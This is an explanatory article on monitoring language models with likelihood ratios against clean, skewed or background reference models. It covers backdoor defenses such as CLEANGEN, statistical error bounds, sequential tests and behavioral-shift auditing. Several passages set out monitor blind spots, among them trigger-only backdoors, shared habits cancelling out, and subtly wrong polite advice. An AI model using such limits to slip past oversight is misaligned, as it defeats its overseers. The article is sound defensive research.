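# Monitoring AI models with likelihood ratios against reference models

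## What a reference-model monitor computes

A reference-model monitor is a program that checks the text going into or coming out of a language model and flags passages whose probability differs sharply between two models. One of the two may be the monitored model itself. The other is a reference model, used only for comparison, such as an earlier version of the same system, a model that its users believe is free of some fault, or a model deliberately trained to behave badly. The monitor computes the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold that an operator has chosen. Researchers have used such ratios to detect text unlike a model's training data, to filter spam, and to catch backdoors, which are behaviors that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a trigger phrase.

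*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Christopher Bishop, who suggested in 1994 treating abnormal data as coming from a second probability distribution and comparing that distribution directly with the distribution of normal data. The second distribution used to be hard to obtain, but anyone can now download a language model, which is a probability distribution over text.

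### Token probabilities and what fine-tuning does to them

A language model takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and an illustrative model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a separate program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. English tokens mostly match whole words, but the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and 27 tokens.

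Scoring a text uses the same machinery without the random draw. The program feeds in the finished text and reads off, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The likelihood of the whole text is the product of these numbers:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given", and T is the number of tokens. A product of several hundred numbers below one is too small to handle comfortably, so programs take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

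log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each token contributes its own term to the sum, so one can find the tokens responsible for the total. The negative of this sum is the loss that developers minimize when they train a language model, so standard training software already computes it.

Developers first pretrain a model, which means training it to predict enormous amounts of web text. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on narrower material, such as examples of instructions and good responses, pairs of better and worse answers, or problems with checkable solutions. Fine-tuning raises the probabilities of some tokens and, because the probabilities at any position add up to one, lowers those of others. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) reports that pretrained models tend to put more probability on filler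 words like "the" and "a" at the start of an answer, and that fine-tuned models shift it toward words relevant to the question.

How widely the changes spread across tokens depends on the kind of training. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to math problems. The two versions gave nearly identical probabilities at more than 83% of token positions, and at more than 98% under a more conservative training method. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate written examples, changed far more positions. When the original model chose a small share of the tokens in text that the improved model was otherwise writing, accuracy fell back to the original level. These results come from math problems, and an unwanted habit may not be equally sparse. But they show that a large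 difference in behavior between two models can depend on a few tokens, which affects how a monitor should combine evidence across tokens.

### The likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a token under two models, A and B, is the probability A assigns to it divided by the probability B assigns to it, given the same preceding text. For a whole text x, the ratio is p_A(x) / p_B(x), which equals the product of the token ratios. The log-likelihood ratio of the text is the sum of the logarithms of the token ratios.

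Suppose A is a skewed reference, a model trained or prompted to favor an unwanted behavior (here, rudeness). B is an ordinary model. The text is "You should never apologize", and the numbers are invented.

| | You | should | never | apologize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed reference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ordinary model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Log-ratio | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.69 |

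The skewed reference gives the sentence a likelihood of 0.024 and the ordinary model gives it 0.0012. The ratio is 20, the product of the per-token ratios 1, 1, 10 and 2. The natural logarithms of these ratios sum to about 3.0, with a mean of about 0.75 per token. About three quarters of the sum comes from "never" and the rest from "apologize". The first two words contribute nothing, because a rude model and a polite one are equally likely to begin that way. The odds that a rude model wrote the sentence also depend on how common rude models are, so a ratio of 20 alone does not mean the odds are twenty to one.

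A monitor has to combine the token ratios into one score, and the method it uses matters more than it appears to. Here is the same sentence beside two other made-up texts.

| Text | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You should never apologize" | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 100 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.05 | 4.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 tokens, one with a ratio of 15 and the rest with a ratio of 1 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 2.7 |

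The sum ranks the hundred-token text highest, the mean ranks the four-word sentence highest, and the maximum ranks the twenty-token text highest. Only the sum is the log-likelihood ratio of the whole text, which a classical theorem shows is the best test between two known distributions. But the sum tends to grow with length, so a long text can get a high score from differences too slight to mean anything. It can also lose a real signal. If fifty more tokens were added to the rude sentence, each 6% less likely under the skewed reference than under the ordinary model, the sum would drop from 3.0 to just below zero. The mean corrects for length but dilutes the signal from a short bad passage inside a long harmless one. The maximum is the natural choice if the telling differences are as sparse as the Qwen team found after reinforcement learning, but a single odd token can set off the alarm.

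Some monitors apply a threshold to each token's ratio instead of to an aggregate. *CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a defense against backdoors, computes the ratio for every token that the monitored model proposes and rejects the token if the ratio reaches 20. Thresholds of 5, 10 and 50 gave similar results. A per-token threshold of 20 would accept every word of "You should never apologize", even though the ratio for the whole sentence is exactly 20.

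Averaging the log-ratio over many texts drawn from model A gives the KL divergence of A from B, a standard measure of how far apart two models are, whereas the monitor's score describes a single text.

### Kinds of reference model

The meaning of a high score depends on which reference model the monitor uses and which model's likelihood is in the numerator. Papers differ on the numerator, so readers can easily interpret a score backwards.

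Zhang and colleagues divide a text's likelihood under a broadly pretrained reference model by its likelihood under a fine-tuned version of that model. If someone has fine-tuned the model on legal documents, a contract will be more probable under the fine-tuned version than under the original, so the ratio will be low. Fine-tuning will raise the probability of a recipe little or not at all, so its ratio will be higher. A high ratio therefore marks text as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the fine-tuning data. The ratio does not measure whether the text is harmful.

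A background model does a similar job more crudely. It is meant to capture only the general statistics of text, so that dividing by its likelihood removes the effect of how common or rare the text is in general. Gangal and colleagues built one in 2020 by training a small network on random combinations of words from the vocabulary, according to Zhang and colleagues. With the background model in the numerator, a high score marks text that it predicts well relative to the specialized model.

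When the reference model is clean, meaning it is believed to be free of the fault in question, the monitored model's probability is usually the numerator of the ratio. A high score then means that the monitored model favors a token that the clean model would rarely produce. CLEANGEN uses this arrangement. "Clean" is relative here, since Li and colleagues require only that the same attacker has not compromised both models. If the clean model is less capable than the monitored one, a high score can also mark a token that is unusual but correct.

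Unlike the other references, a skewed reference goes in the numerator of the likelihood ratio, with an ordinary model in the denominator. A high score means that the text resembles what a badly behaved model would write. The other references flag departures from something normal, whereas this one is used to find a particular kind of bad behavior, which someone has to define with examples or instructions.

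The reference can even be the same model with a different prompt. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) uses this approach to detect plagiarism. One model scores a passage twice, once alone and once after a candidate source, and the gain in each token's log-probability measures how much the source helps predict the passage. A monitor could replace the source with an instruction to misbehave. This requires no second set of weights, but the quality of the score is limited by how well the model responds to the prompt.

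Any of these scores can use one reference model or two. A one-reference score is a ratio between the monitored model and a reference, as in CLEANGEN or the legal-documents example. A two-reference score is a ratio between a bad reference model and a good one, and does not use the monitored model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues computed a two-reference score for spam by fine-tuning one copy of a model on spam and another on legitimate messages, then comparing the two. In the rude sentence, the score of 3.0 is a one-reference score if the ordinary model is the monitored model. If the ordinary model is a stand-in, 3.0 is a two-reference score, and it would be the same whether the monitored model assigned "never" a probability of 0.9 or 0.001.

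One-reference and two-reference scores miss different problems. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes a model recommend an obscure brand of soap. A two-reference score built from a rude reference and a polite one stays near zero, because neither is especially likely to mention the soap. A one-reference score against a clean model would rise sharply at the brand name. But if the monitored model and its reference learned the same bad habit from the same web pages, the one-reference score cancels the habit out, while a pair of references trained to differ on exactly that habit could still detect it.

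### Perplexity filters, guard models and probes

A perplexity filter uses one model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so surprising text scores high. The rude sentence has a perplexity of about 5.4 under the ordinary model and 2.5 under the skewed reference. A filter using only the ordinary model would give a polite sentence containing an unusual surname about the same score as the rude one. Dividing the ordinary model's perplexity by the reference's removes the surprise that both models share. For the rude sentence, this gives 2.1, the exponential of its mean log-ratio of 0.75.

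Filters that rely on the monitored model's own probabilities also get no signal when the model is confidently wrong. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this with synthetic token streams. A detector based on the model's own log-probabilities caught only 42% of streams in which the model was stuck in a confident loop, and raised false alarms on 63% of healthy ones. The streams were built to expose the problem, so these percentages may not be typical. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) used real math solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, with the least probable token in each reasoning step as the warning sign. That signal detected about half of the failures at a setting where a separately trained scorer of reasoning steps detected more than 90%. Neither experiment tested a likelihood ratio, but both show why a second model might be worth running.

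A guard model is a classifier trained on labeled examples to judge whether a conversation is safe, and it can return a category along with its verdict. A likelihood ratio comes from models trained to predict text, and computing it doesn't require labels for individual conversations. The difference is smaller with a skewed reference, because its training data is effectively a collection of bad examples.

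A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers. It can in principle pick up information that never reaches the output, whereas a likelihood ratio depends only on how probable the visible tokens are. Probes need access to the monitored model's internals but take very little compute to run. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related monitor that uses a model's own layers while the model processes the prompt. This monitor needed no additional model and kept speed within 0.1% of the unmonitored model on two systems.

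### Access, tokenizers and computing cost

The first requirement is a model that can return the probability of text it did not generate. This is routine with open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs*, a documentation page for software that runs such models, describes a setting that returns the log-probability of every prompt token.

Access to log-probabilities has been getting worse for closed models, which outsiders can reach only through an app or a programming interface (API). According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which covers releases up to March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned log-probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five, but only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and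 Anthropic has never offered it for Claude.

An interface that returns log-probabilities may return them only for tokens the model has just generated. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) encountered this limit with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and instead asked each model a yes-or-no question and compared the log-probabilities of the two answers, which is a weaker measurement. Such an interface could still supply the monitored model's half of a one-reference score, because the monitored model wrote the text, but it could not supply the reference's half. If the monitored model's interface returns no log-probabilities, an outsider can only use a two-reference score from open models. These limits do not apply to the developer of a closed model.

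The second requirement is a shared tokenizer. If one tokenizer keeps "apologize" whole and another splits it into "apolog" and "ize", the two models assign probabilities to different events, and a token-level ratio has no meaning. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) restricts its token-level comparison to models with a common tokenizer for this reason. Whole-text likelihoods can still be compared, but averaging them fairly is hard. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) consider models that have learned nothing and spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary, and the one with the smallest vocabulary looks best when likelihood is averaged per token.

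The usual remedy is to divide by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, but this does not fully work either. Schaeffer and Koyejo found a gap of 0.88 bits per byte between untrained models using two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size. Over a text of 1,000 bytes, that gap produces a log-ratio of 880 bits, even though neither model has had any training. Untrained models are the extreme case, but a threshold set for one pair of tokenizers is not safe to use for another. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) gives methods for converting probabilities between vocabularies built by byte-pair encoding, a common way to construct tokenizers, if both start from the same basic alphabet. Li and colleagues use a simpler approach and build their reference from a model that already has the right tokenizer.

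Third, using a reference model takes extra computation. Writing a text takes one run of the model, a forward pass, for every token. Scoring a finished text takes a single forward pass for all the tokens together, because the whole text is already there. CLEANGEN uses this by letting the monitored model write four tokens and then checking all four at once. Averaged over five attacks, generation took 1.30 times as long as without the defense, compared with 1.85 times when the reference checked each token separately. With batches of 20 tokens, the figure rose to 1.93, because CLEANGEN replaces a suspicious token and discards everything after it. A monitor that only raises alarms would avoid that waste. Both kinds of monitor need memory for a second model, and *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* puts CLEANGEN's hardware requirement at twice the usual number of graphics processors.

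### Measuring how well a monitor works

Once a monitor has a threshold, two numbers describe its performance. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both but never lowers either.

Even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle. Given 10,000 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag 80 of the harmful conversations and 100 of the harmless ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

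Researchers can compare monitors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the score is informative but tends to rank good cases above bad ones.

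A monitor with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms for most people to want to run it. On CLINC150, a collection of short user requests, Zhang and colleagues' ratio reached an AUROC of 0.917 with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At the threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests, it also flagged 38% of the familiar ones.

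## Why the likelihood ratio is the best test, and what that assumes

A monitor can score text in many ways, but any score with a threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) that, when the two possible sources of the data are fully known, no other score misses fewer cases than the likelihood ratio at the same rate of false alarms.

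Neyman and Pearson wanted rules that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run. They did not think a test could settle whether a particular hypothesis is true. They compared the two kinds of error to convicting an innocent man and acquitting a guilty one. Mathematics can be used to minimize one error for a given rate of the other, but the right balance depends on the consequences, such as whether the punishment is death or a fine. Similarly, a monitor's operator has to weigh reviewers' time against the harm the monitor misses.

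### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose a text x comes either from a good model, which gives it probability p_good(x), or from a bad model, which gives it p_bad(x). A test is a choice of which texts to flag. Its false positive rate is the total probability of those texts under the good model, and its recall is their total probability under the bad model. According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the test with the highest recall for a given maximum false positive rate flags the texts for which p_bad(x) / p_good(x) is at least some threshold c, where c is chosen so that the false positive rate equals that maximum.

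Here is an invented example with only four possible replies and an allowance of 5%.

| Reply | Good model | Bad model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd but polite joke | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| A direct insult | 0.02 | 0.30 | 15 |
| A sarcastic remark | 0.03 | 0.24 | 8 |
| An ordinary answer | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.48 |

The ratio test flags the insult and the sarcastic remark, which together make up exactly 5% of the good model's replies and 54% of the bad model's. A perplexity filter flags the replies that are least probable under the good model, so it would flag the joke first and then the insult. It would have to stop there, because adding the sarcastic remark would raise the false positive rate to 6%, above the 5% limit. Its recall would be 31%, because the joke uses up part of that limit but is just as rare from the bad model.

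The proof is short. Let R be the set of texts that the ratio test flags, and let S be any other set with the same false positive rate. Ignore the texts that belong to both. The rest of R and the rest of S have equal probability under the good model, because the two sets started equal and lost the same texts. Every text left in R is at least c times as probable under the bad model as under the good one, and every text left in S is less than c times as probable. So

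p_bad(rest of R) ≥ c × p_good(rest of R) = c × p_good(rest of S) ≥ p_bad(rest of S)

Adding the shared texts back to both sides shows that R has at least as much recall as S. The logarithm of the ratio gives the same test because it ranks texts in the same order.

### How a monitor breaks the assumptions

The lemma assumes that both distributions are known. Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis simple if it specifies every probability and composite if it leaves some unspecified, and the lemma compares two simple hypotheses. A monitor can compute its own models' probabilities exactly, but its operator wants to know whether a reply is harmful or acceptable. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of harmful replies or of acceptable ones, so the reference models stand in for them.

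The same difficulty arises in detecting AI-written text. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to this problem and finds that the best score is the text's probability under the AI model divided by its probability under the true distribution of human writing. No one can compute that denominator, so detection methods replace it with a second language model, a file-compression program or an average over reworded versions of the text. Performance depends heavily on the substitute. Binoculars, which uses two language models, performed best of the methods tested, while the compression method did relatively poorly at detecting AI-written text, even though both approximate the same ratio.

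The lemma also assumes that the text came from one of the two distributions. With a two-reference score, the text usually came from neither, because the monitored model wrote it. A garbled reply might have a probability of 10⁻⁸⁰ under the bad reference and 10⁻⁹⁰ under the good one. The ratio is ten billion, but we can safely conclude only that neither reference is likely to produce that reply.

*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives an example from random number generators. Truly random bits can't be compressed, so if a program like zip shortens a generator's output, the output is not random. The number of bits saved is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio between a distribution implied by zip and a series of fair coin flips. A saving of 20 bits corresponds to a ratio of about a million, which is strong evidence against the coin flips but does not show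 that zip produced the bits. Likewise, a high score against an ordinary model can be good evidence that the ordinary model did not write the text, but much weaker evidence that the text has the fault the skewed reference was trained to show.

Finally, there may be many kinds of bad behavior, and the best test for one may be poor for another. Neyman and Pearson studied measurements with a known spread and an unknown average. They found that one test is best against every alternative with a higher average than expected, but no single test is best when the average could be either higher or lower, and there they settled for a compromise. A test that uses a rude reference model might detect many degrees of rudeness well, but the lemma gives no reason to expect it to be the best test for sabotage.

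### Classifiers that learn the same ratio

You can also estimate the ratio without computing either likelihood. Collect equal numbers of texts from the good and bad sources, and train a classifier to predict which source each text came from. With the standard training loss, the best possible output for a text x is the fraction of its appearances that come from the bad source:

c(x) = p_bad(x) / (p_bad(x) + p_good(x))

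Dividing c(x) by 1 − c(x) cancels their shared denominator and leaves p_bad(x) / p_good(x), as *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) shows. For example, the sentence "You should never apologize" had a likelihood of 0.024 under a rude model and 0.0012 under an ordinary one, so the ideal classifier would output 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.0012), or about 0.952. Dividing 0.952 by 0.048 gives about 20, which is also the likelihood ratio, 0.024 / 0.0012.

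If the training set contains nine ordinary texts for every rude one, the ideal output drops to about 0.69 and the odds to 2.2. Multiplying the odds by nine corrects for the imbalance and gives 20 again. You don't need the correction to run a test at a chosen false positive rate. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) proves that any score that ranks cases in the same order as the ratio gives an equivalent test.

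A guard model and a pair of reference models would agree if both were trained perfectly on the same two sources, but in practice they make different errors. The guard model is a classifier, so it only has to learn what separates the two sources. The reference models have to get two entire distributions right, and their errors multiply across tokens. If the bad reference overstates each token's ratio by 5%, the ratio for a hundred-token reply will be about 130 times too high. But a classifier has trouble with very large ratios. To express a ratio of 10,000 it must output 0.9999 rather than 0.999, and learning the difference would take many thousands of examples. Language models easily reach such ratios by multiplying token probabilities, though the ratios may still be inaccurate.

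### A limit on one-reference scores

Scores that use one reference model are subject to a limit that holds even if we don't know what bad behavior looks like. Suppose the monitored model p wrote the text x, and let r be any reference model. The limit applies to the ratio r(x) / p(x), which a monitor uses when it compares a skewed reference directly with the monitored model.

Consider all the texts for which r(x) / p(x) is at least k. For each of them, p(x) is at most r(x) / k. Adding up over all these texts, their total probability under p is at most 1/k times their total probability under r, which cannot be more than 1. So the monitored model writes a text with a ratio of k or more at most 1/k of the time. Chugg and colleagues reach the same result by showing that the ratio averages 1 on text drawn from p, since

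Σ p(x) × r(x)/p(x) = Σ r(x) = 1

A quantity that is never negative and averages 1 can be 100 or more at most 1% of the time. According to *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021), the statistician Richard Royall called this a universal bound and summed it up as "strong evidence cannot be misleading very often".

If the monitored model is behaving well, a threshold of 1,000 will falsely flag at most one reply in 1,000, whatever the reference model is and however badly it was trained. The operator doesn't need any labeled examples to know this. The true rate is often much lower. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that the bound is generally conservative, so an operator who measures the false positive rate on real replies can usually lower the threshold and catch more misbehavior.

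But the limit holds for everything the monitored model writes, including its bad replies. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are bad and the threshold is 100. The monitor can flag at most 1% of all replies, so it can catch at most a tenth of the bad ones. With a threshold of k, recall cannot exceed 1 divided by the product of k and the share of replies that are bad.

| Share of replies that are bad | Highest recall, k = 10 | Highest recall, k = 100 | Highest recall, k = 1,000 |
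|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The limit does no harm when a model rarely misbehaves, but it is severe when misbehavior is the norm. If a model insults people 90% of the time, the rude reference can't be much more likely to insult them, so the ratio stays small. The limit also applies to each prompt separately. A backdoored model might misbehave in only one in a million conversations overall but almost every time it sees its trigger, so the top row of the table applies to prompts containing the trigger.

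Several common setups escape the limit, for better or worse:

- A two-reference score has neither the protection nor the handicap, because the monitored model's probability is not in the ratio. If the monitored model answers every question with "You should never apologize", a rude reference and an ordinary one will give a ratio of 20 every time. A one-reference score could reach 20 in at most 5% of replies.
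- With the ratio turned over, so that the monitored model is in the numerator, the limit applies to text that the reference wrote. Li and colleagues' backdoor defense uses this direction. A planted token with a probability of 0.99 under the monitored model and 0.001 under the clean one scores 990 every time it appears. Keeping this ratio low also bounds how much likelier harm is under the monitored model than under its reference.
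- The denominator must use the context in which the model actually wrote the text. If the model received a hidden system prompt and the monitor leaves it out, the limit fails. The reference may have an extra instruction to misbehave, as long as someone fixed that instruction before the reply existed.
- Sampling settings matter in the same way. Suppose a model gives its favorite token a probability of 0.6, the reference gives that token 0.9, and the software always picks the most probable token. The computed ratio is 1.5 every time, and after ten such tokens it is about 58. The limit would allow that in fewer than 2% of replies. To restore it, the monitor has to compute p with the settings that the software used.
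- A threshold of 1 or below makes the limit empty. A reference identical to the monitored model has a ratio of exactly 1 on every text, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag them all.

The limit on false alarms also depends on how a monitor combines tokens. The same limit applies to the product of the token ratios and to each token's ratio separately, but it is looser for the largest ratio in a reply, because every token is another chance for a false alarm. In a reply of 100 tokens, the chance that at least one token has a ratio of 1,000 or more could be as high as 10%.

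### Rare failures and false alarms

The rarer bad replies are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor has 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A million replies will include 100 bad ones, and the monitor will catch 50 of them. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 200 is real.

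The same calculation works with odds. Before looking at a reply, the odds that it is bad are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterward:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

An alarm from this monitor is 50 times as likely on a bad reply as on a harmless one. For half of the alarms to be real, that ratio would have to be about 10,000. At the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.005%, or one harmless reply in 20,000.

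A computed ratio of 10,000 isn't necessarily enough to show that a reply is bad, since a hundred tokens that are each only 10% more probable under the bad reference give a ratio of about 13,800. The formula for the odds is only right if the two references give the actual probabilities of bad and harmless replies, which they almost never do. It is safer to measure how often bad and harmless replies reach a given score, and to use the ratio of those two frequencies.

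Measuring very low false positive rates takes a lot of data. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for monitoring AI agents, gives a formula for the smallest number of good examples that can support a threshold. To be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 1%, the operator needs at least 299 good examples. For a rate of one in 20,000, the minimum is about 60,000, and an operator with only that many has to set the threshold at the highest score among them. The examples also have to resemble future traffic, so a new product or a new group of users could invalidate the threshold.

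An operator can do better by judging something that persists, such as an account or a model version, because evidence builds up over many replies. Suppose one account in 10,000 is misusing a model, and the monitor from the example flags half of the replies to that account and 1% of the replies to others. If the alarms are independent, three alarms on three replies have a combined likelihood ratio of 50³, or 125,000, which makes the odds of misuse about 12 to 1. Alarms on the same account are rarely independent, since a novelist writing about poisons will set off the same false alarm repeatedly, but it still makes sense to add up evidence over time.

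### Testing as evidence arrives

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that adds up log-likelihood ratios one observation at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The user chooses two error rates, and these set an upper and a lower threshold. Suppose the user accepts a 1% chance of raising an alarm on a good source and a 5% chance of clearing a bad one. The thresholds are

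upper: log(0.95 / 0.01) ≈ 4.55

lower: log(0.05 / 0.99) ≈ −2.99

The upper threshold is the logarithm of 95, about 4.6, because a bad source should reach it 95% of the time and a good source 1% of the time. The test continues while the total is between the two thresholds. The rude sentence's log-ratio of 3.0 falls between them, but a second sentence with the same score would bring the total to 6.0 and raise the alarm. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that when observations are independent, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average.

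When the text comes from the bad model, each reply raises the total on average by the KL divergence of the bad model from the good one. If that divergence is 0.1 per reply, the total will reach 4.55 after roughly 46 replies, and if it is 0.01, after about 455. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) describes the divergence as the growth rate of a gambler's money, an interpretation that J. L. Kelly proposed in 1956. A gambler who bets according to the bad model, at odds set by the good model, doubles their money about every seven replies when the divergence is 0.1.

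Differences too small to detect reliably in a single reply can become clear over many. According to Koike and colleagues, any test's accuracy on single texts from an even mix can exceed 50% by at most the square root of one eighth of the KL divergence. With a divergence of 0.02, that limits accuracy to 55%, but a good pair of reference models would reach a likelihood ratio of 100 after about 230 independent replies. If a bad model behaves exactly like a good one, the divergence is zero and more replies won't help.

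The test gets longer only slowly as the allowed error rate falls, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the error rate. Cutting the false alarm rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, raises the upper threshold from 4.55 to 9.16, so the test takes about twice as long.

All of this assumes that the bad reference matches the actual bad source. If it doesn't, the average change in the total per reply is the actual source's divergence from the good reference minus its divergence from the bad reference. For example, a model might politely give subtly wrong advice when the bad reference is rude and the good reference is polite. Its text is closer to the good reference, so the total falls on average with each reply, and the monitor increasingly favors the good reference even though the advice is wrong.

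A monitor on a deployed model has no natural point to stop and declare the model good, so it may use only the upper threshold. The 1/k limit still applies. Chugg and colleagues explain that, by a 1939 result of Jean Ville, the chance that the running ratio ever reaches k is at most 1/k if the text comes from the model in the denominator, no matter how long the monitor runs or how often someone checks it. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes this bound as "quite tight" in practice, so a monitor that checks after every token gives up little for the guarantee.

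A running total is slow to detect a problem when a model starts out well and changes later. If the total falls by 0.1 per reply over 1,000 good replies, it is at −100 when the model changes. If it then rises by 0.1 per reply, it needs another 1,000 replies to get back to zero. A common remedy is to reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The monitor then responds much faster, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, so what matters is how long that takes.

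Sadhuka and colleagues used sequential testing to detect when an AI agent was going to fail at a task. After each of the agent's actions, a separate model scores the work so far. Their method, E-valuator, trains simple classifiers on these scores and converts the outputs into an estimated likelihood ratio between failing and successful runs. Because the ratio is an estimate, they set the threshold using held-out successful runs rather than Ville's bound. Across six datasets and three agents, E-valuator controlled false alarms better and caught more failures than the alternatives they tried, using a few hundred training examples. On one dataset, stopping runs flagged as likely failures preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The method needs examples labeled as successes and failures, but not the agent's token probabilities.

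### Auditing a deployed model for changes in behavior

A company that fine-tunes a model after its safety evaluation, or a regulator that certified the original version, may want to know whether the model still behaves as it did. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2025) present a sequential test for this task, which they call behavioral shift auditing. The test uses only the models' replies, so it would work on a closed model that returns no log-probabilities.

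The auditor sends each prompt to the original model and to the current one. A scoring program rates both replies from 0 to 1 for some behavior, such as toxicity. A small neural network then places a bet that it can tell the two models' scores apart. If φ is the network, b the original model's score and b′ the current model's score, the bettor's money is multiplied by

1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)

The network's outputs stay between −0.5 and 0.5, so the money never becomes negative. Suppose the network has learned to give 0.1 to scores typical of the original model and −0.1 to scores typical of the current one. Each prompt on which both models produce typical scores multiplies the money by 1.2. A bettor who starts with $1 has more than $20 after 17 such prompts in a row. If the model has not changed, gains and losses balance on average and, by Ville's bound, the money reaches $20 at most 5% of the time,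 so the auditor raises an alarm at $20. The network trains only on earlier prompts, because a bettor who saw the result in advance could always win.

In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on unsafe answers, saving ten versions of each during training. They compared these with the originals on prompts designed to draw out toxic text. The test detected almost 80% of even the least altered Llama versions within 2,000 prompts, and the more altered ones took fewer prompts. When they compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds, false alarms stayed below 5% through 4,000 prompts.

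They also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test meant for a sample whose size is fixed in advance. Repeating it after every batch of prompts produced false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test's highest rate was 4.2%. There were only 24 runs per model, so these rates amount to two false alarms against one or none. Theory predicts a difference in this direction, because every extra look gives a fixed-sample test another chance to raise a false alarm.

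Most updates change a model's behavior a little, so the test has an adjustable tolerance. It divides each bet's payoff by e^ε, where ε is the largest acceptable distance between the two sets of scores. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation and mathematics, and toxicity rose in all five cases. With a low tolerance, the test detected all five models in every run. The most toxic one had been fine-tuned to describe computer code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, and it was more toxic than a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less.

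The choice of tolerance can decide the result. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to the change caused by adding example translations to Llama's prompt. The test distinguished the 8-billion-parameter Llama from Aya, a model specialized for many languages, in nearly every run after 100 samples. With larger versions of both models, it found no significant difference in ten runs of up to 600 samples. The examples had raised the larger Llama's translation score from 0.079 to 0.121, and Aya scored 0.123, so the tolerance covered almost the whole gap between the two models.

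Reducing each reply to one number makes the test simple but discards most of the information in the text. An alarm means that the scores have changed, but someone still has to find the replies responsible. The test also needs a program that can score the behavior, and Richter and colleagues point out that designing one for deception or deliberate underperformance is still an open problem. They add that the test isn't meant to find backdoors. If a model misbehaves only after a secret phrase, its toxicity scores on ordinary prompts will stay the same, so the test won't detect the change.

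## Detecting unfamiliar text: why raw likelihood misleads and a ratio helps

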